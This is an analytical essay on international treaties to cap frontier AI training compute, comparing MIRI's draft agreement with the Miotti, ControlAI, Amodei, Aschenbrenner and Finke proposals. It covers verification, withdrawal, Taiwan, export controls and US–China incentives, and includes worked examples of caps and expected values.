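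These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of 2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the proposed ban would allow. MIRI counts about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. People could keep using all of these models, but developers could not train larger successors. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what AI systems can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

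To enforce the cap, governments have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any group of chips with more capacity than sixteen H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Few individuals would own that many, since sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. The paper estimates that sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little harm. Each party would have 120 days to declare every larger cluster and move it into a monitored facility, where the owners could still run existing models. This may be optimistic, because the paper expects governments to find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily but to have real difficulty below 100 chips, and it is uncertain whether they could find one with 1,000.

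A fixed cap would also weaken over time. Each year, developers have historically needed about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability. If that continued for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The draft therefore bans or controls research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into better AI chips, which makes the agreement far more intrusive than a limit on data centres.

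### A council of two

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated companion text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seems to be an earlier version. It has the same thresholds but would have given power to many more governments.

| | Apparent earlier version | Version of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | Fifteen states: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, with room to add others |
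| Decisions | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | An international agency reviews it; 30 days without a reply counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Information about declared training | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | Both governments receive it |

Neither the United States nor China could be outvoted in the new council, which removes the main fear the Soviet Union had about the control body proposed in 1946. But either one could also cheat and block an inspection of itself, because a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus. In what appears to be an earlier version, a majority of the fifteen members could have ordered one. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by having both governments use their own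 intelligence services to check compliance.

Under the approval rule, an American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from a Chinese official in its data centre, and a Chinese company would need the same from an American official.

The draft makes joining easier for America's main rival partly by making it harder for other countries, which would have much less say. The two council members could amend the agreement on their own, and their amendments would bind all the other parties. Britain, France and Russia had permanent seats in the companion text but have none in the newer one. Scher and colleagues accept that such countries will join only if it serves their interests, and leave the council's final membership to negotiation.

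### What inspectors would do

Inspectors would monitor the declared facilities continuously. They could install cameras, measure power use and heat, and repeat some of the declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

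Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, but its inspectors checked vehicles leaving a missile plant and could not enter the plant. Inspectors of AI chips would at first need regular access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that monitoring devices built into chips will eventually replace many visits, and think the most relevant estimate for developing secure devices is two to five years.

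Research is harder to monitor than computing because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. American and Chinese officials would therefore interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and place auditors in some high-risk organisations. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

### Staying out and leaving

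Many Cold War proposals would have left a state that refused to join in roughly the same position as before. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a state outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If it tried to build superintelligence, the parties could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would also promise not to treat a justified attack of this kind as aggression.

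Leaving would be almost as hard. A party could withdraw on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to destroy or surrender its monitored chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. It would still be open to attack after it left. A great power could hardly treat this as a real right to leave, so it might hesitate to join.

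Scher and colleagues defend this severity by arguing that a single state building superintelligence would endanger everyone. If they are right, tolerating outsiders makes no sense, but a government that doubts the danger would see two powers claiming the right to bomb other countries' computers. Nuclear-armed outsiders would also be hard to coerce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

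### Getting there in stages

The proposal sketches a possible sequence, on the expectation that governments will not sign all this at once. The United States and China would start by declaring that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods together. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps.

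The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although they have not completed the first. The confidential reports would be a much bigger step because they would include the locations and capacities of data centres. Like the Soviet Union with its uranium in 1946, a government would have to reveal something valuable before it knew whether the other side would accept any limits. China might be especially reluctant to list its data centres for a state that could later claim the right to destroy them.

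### The 2023 treaty and *A Narrow Path*

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI's draft did, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Miotti's treaty is much shorter than MIRI's and would be open to every state. It would take effect after two ratifications, so two small countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without binding either major AI power.

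Miotti's proposal is stricter than MIRI's in one respect, because parties would have to prohibit the possession and use of systems above the cap as well as their development. Read literally, this would have required the United States to switch off GPT-4, whereas MIRI would let people keep using existing models. But Miotti leaves most of the verification for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith about independent inspectors and an international agency. The ban would come before the controls, roughly as in the Soviet proposal of 1946, and the United States would probably raise the same objection.

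Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. It proposes that countries first prohibit superintelligence for twenty years and create national regulators to license AI development, and then build international institutions to keep rivalry from undoing these rules. Critics object that the plan assumes a kind of regulator that China's system does not have. China regulates AI, but its regulators answer to the Communist Party and could not refuse a project the party's leaders wanted.

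This objection is stronger against the plan's institutions than against a treaty with China. A treaty does not require an independent regulator as long as each government can stop its own laboratories, and the Chinese government can probably do that more easily than the US government. But other governments would have little reason to believe a Chinese regulator's reports and would need foreign inspectors, so a plan that relied on each country's own regulator would have to become more like MIRI's.

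### Starting with America's allies

Other writers would leave China out at first. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead by building AI quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred accepting the offer to competing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argued that year in *Situational Awareness* for offering China terms once the United States was clearly going to win.

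These plans try to bring China in by making it worse to stay out, not by asking less of it. By the time China joined, it would have lost its main claim, because it would be entering a group formed to stay ahead of it, on terms it had no part in writing. China also has strong reason to prevent this by building faster in the meantime, as Stalin did during the American atomic monopoly.

The plans are appealing because a group of allies can act sooner. The United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced chips, and they could agree on common safety rules without China's consent. Rules on testing or security might be worth having even if China never joined, but a cap on training would not be, because members would be holding back while China caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about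 six months.

### How a cap would end

A government deciding whether to join will also want to know when the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the closing provisions of eight earlier arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None of the arrangements specified conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. The provisions mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

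Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed a treaty capping AI training, and that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He compares several conditions for raising the cap, including a fixed date, a period without AI accidents and agreement among experts that development has become safe. But companies could prepare for a known expiry date, and someone could cause an accident to keep the cap in place. A council of experts might be more accurate, but governments would be handing it a decision they regard as their own.

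Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it, and its proposals would need the parties' agreement. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. A party could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose four months because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre in as little as that, and the members would want time to respond.

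MIRI's agreement has no expiry date and can be changed only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the cap in place indefinitely. Under Finke's agreement, either could let the cap expire by rejecting the proposed conditions and refusing an extension. Finke's agreement is much easier to join, but each side would have to prepare for the other to leave. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

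### Which claims a treaty could leave alone

American and Chinese officials have made several claims that a treaty might affect. Drafters could stay silent on a claim, postpone it, reserve it with a without-prejudice clause, or settle it. The table applies these options to a treaty with a verified cap on training.

| Claim | Who makes it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Technological lead | United States | A high cap postpones the question, but the treaty must eventually settle it |
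| Catching up | China | The same |
| Export controls on chips | The United States imposes them and China objects | Reserve both positions |
| Secrecy of military computing | Both | Settle how much computing can escape full inspection |
| Political control at home | Mainly China | Stay silent on what AI may tell people, but settle access to researchers |
| Taiwan | Both | Reserve its status, but settle how to monitor its chip factories |

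A treaty cannot simply exempt whatever a government calls sensitive, including military computing. At the speed MIRI assumes, a secret site with 10,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and a site with 100 could reach it in about four months. A treaty could perhaps allow each side a small quota of secret chips, but both armed forces will want far more than 100. The MIRI draft provides for less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreigners inside. This eases Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off but makes the inspection less reliable. Scher and colleagues add that governments might consider it unfair to apply different rules to different sites.

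A cap on computation need not affect what China lets its chatbots say, but the ban on research would be harder for Beijing to accept. It would have to let American officials interview its scientists and protect citizens who reported secret projects to foreigners. The difficulty for the United States is that the agreement would stop Americans from publishing some of their discoveries. American law already restricts information about nuclear weapons, even when private citizens produce it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. Drafters could remove the clause on asylum for people who report secret projects and let each government send an observer to the interviews, as MIRI's draft already permits. The parties would then be less likely to learn of small projects that satellites cannot detect.

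Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so any treaty that tracks new chips has to account for it. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspection through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for chips would let governments keep their views on whether Taiwan is a state.

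The details would be harder than in the nuclear case, because China would sit on the council that controlled the inspectorate. Taiwan would be opening its most valuable factories to a body whose decisions Beijing could veto. The draft also assumes that parties will deny chip-making machines to anyone outside the agreement. Taiwan would need an explicit exception, or the treaty could cut off the factories it depends on. All three governments might accept a clause on Taiwan's status combined with inspectors from neutral countries. But if China insisted that its signature covered Taiwan, the United States could not accept the text without taking a position on the island's status.

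### A cap on training runs, worked through

Whether a cap on training compute would preserve one state's lead or let the other catch up depends on where the cap is set. In a hypothetical example that ignores improvements in methods, the leading state has trained a model with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the trailing state has trained one with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each can quadruple its largest training run every year.

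| Cap | State ahead | State behind | Ratio of their largest models after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches 128 units | Reaches 32 units | 4 to 1 |
| 0.01 units (10²⁴ FLOP) | Keeps its old model and trains nothing larger | The same | 4 to 1 |
| 8 units | Stops growing at once | Draws level after one year | 1 to 1 |
| 32 units | Stops after one year | Draws level after two years | 1 to 1 |

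A cap at or above the leader's present level eventually removes the lead, because the state behind can keep advancing after the leader has to stop. A cap far below both states' present levels preserves the gap between their existing models, so the state behind gives up its chance to catch up and the leader gives up its chance to pull further ahead.

MIRI's proposed cap is low. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their agreement, but on these figures the cap by itself would partly preserve that lead. The lead would shrink for other reasons. For example, Chinese companies could buy advanced chips again, and both governments would learn about each other's supervised training. China could also ask for access to the best existing American models in return for accepting a low cap, and granting that access would directly give away some of the lead.

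Export controls can be set aside more easily. A clause could provide that no party gives up its right to restrict chip sales or its objection to such restrictions. The treaty would count chips wherever they were, without deciding who should have been allowed to buy them. Some chips in China probably arrived in breach of American rules, and Beijing would not declare them if Washington could use the declaration to punish the suppliers. The clause should therefore also bar parties from using a declaration as evidence of an export offence.

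Like the Antarctic clause on territory, this would let two governments cooperate without resolving their dispute. The controls would still harm China. With a cap of 8 units, a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a maximum-sized run in about three months, while a state with 25,000 would need about a year. Neither government would have to give up anything it has now, since the United States would keep an advantage below the cap and China could still object to the controls.

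MIRI's draft proposes a bigger bargain. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead, so the United States would lose most of its power to deny them to China. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's approval, which Washington could still block. The research ban would also stop Chinese companies from improving their methods of making AI chips, while Taiwan's factories remained more advanced. China could buy foreign chips but would lose its best route to making equally good ones.

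No similar clause can protect America's lead in AI. A government can keep a territorial claim on paper for decades without acting on it, but a country keeps a technological lead only by having better systems than its rival and continuing to improve them. If the treaty stated that it did not prejudice America's claim to lead in AI, but the cap still applied, the statement would change nothing. If the statement let American companies exceed the cap, China would have no reason to observe the cap. A clause protecting China's right to catch up would have the same problem.

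### Would a treaty both could sign limit anything?

The two governments could most easily agree on a cap that neither expects to reach soon. Downs and colleagues would not count full compliance with such a treaty as an achievement, and in its first years they would be right. In the example, the cap of 32 units changes nobody's behaviour for a year.

The cap would begin to matter after that. A high cap has some value because it would give the parties time to count their chips and test inspections before anything important depended on the result. Governments have used such limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still allowed underground nuclear explosions of up to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues believe it at least slowed the development of larger warheads. The weakness is that each government makes its concessions later, when it may have changed its mind. If it can leave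 on four months' notice, it may do so just before the cap begins to constrain it.

A high cap also does not address dangers that arise below it. MIRI chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and a mistake might be impossible to correct. Anyone who shares this view cannot count a high cap as a modest first success, because a catastrophe could happen while every party was complying.

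### The cost of waiting

Even if China would eventually join a good treaty, negotiating one could take longer than the technology allows. Chips are spreading to more owners, and Scher and colleagues warn that secret state data centres may follow. Their draft also assumes that AI systems already in use cannot do much to build better ones, which they thought was true in August 2025. If that changes, inspectors will have to check how people use existing models as well as what they train, which is considerably harder. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought AI was arguably in the early stages of speeding up its own development, because coding agents had become so important to AI engineering.

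The United States could track its own chips, pay for research into secure monitoring devices and train inspectors without waiting for China, imposing a cap alone or giving up any of its claims. MIRI recommends steps of this kind. They would be useful under almost any later treaty, and some would help enforce American law even without one. But they would not slow AI development, so they answer the objection only if there is still time to negotiate afterwards.

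### Whether fear changes what is vital

Most of the obstacles to a treaty depend on governments continuing to value a lead as they do now. Scher and colleagues think this could change. They wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop developing AI, but that leaders who understood the danger would find the will to stop. Finke assumes that the governments signing a cap would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and he expects this fear to make them care less about sovereignty and precedent.

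Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100, and humans losing control of AI at −1,000, and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. If it sees no danger of humans losing control, racing has an expected value of 20 and a treaty that stops the race has a value of 0, so it races. If it believes that any winner has a chance *c* of losing control, the expected value of racing is 20 − 1,020*c*, and the treaty is better if *c* exceeds about 2%.

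If the government trusts its own engineers and fears only the rival's, racing is worth 20 − 360*c*, and the treaty becomes better only when *c* exceeds about 5.6%. Even then, the government would most like the rival alone to stop. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, which would favour a treaty in either case. But the values in this calculation are invented, and it leaves out the risk that the rival cheats. A government that valued victory more highly, or expected inspections to fail, could accept the 10% estimate and still race.

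Fear is therefore most likely to reduce what governments demand in return for joining if both believe that neither can control the technology. Rendall and colleagues see some chance of this because, to them, China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Progress in AI could also have the opposite effect. A leader who expects a superintelligent system to obey whoever builds it will value the lead more as the system gets closer, and will demand more in return for giving it up.
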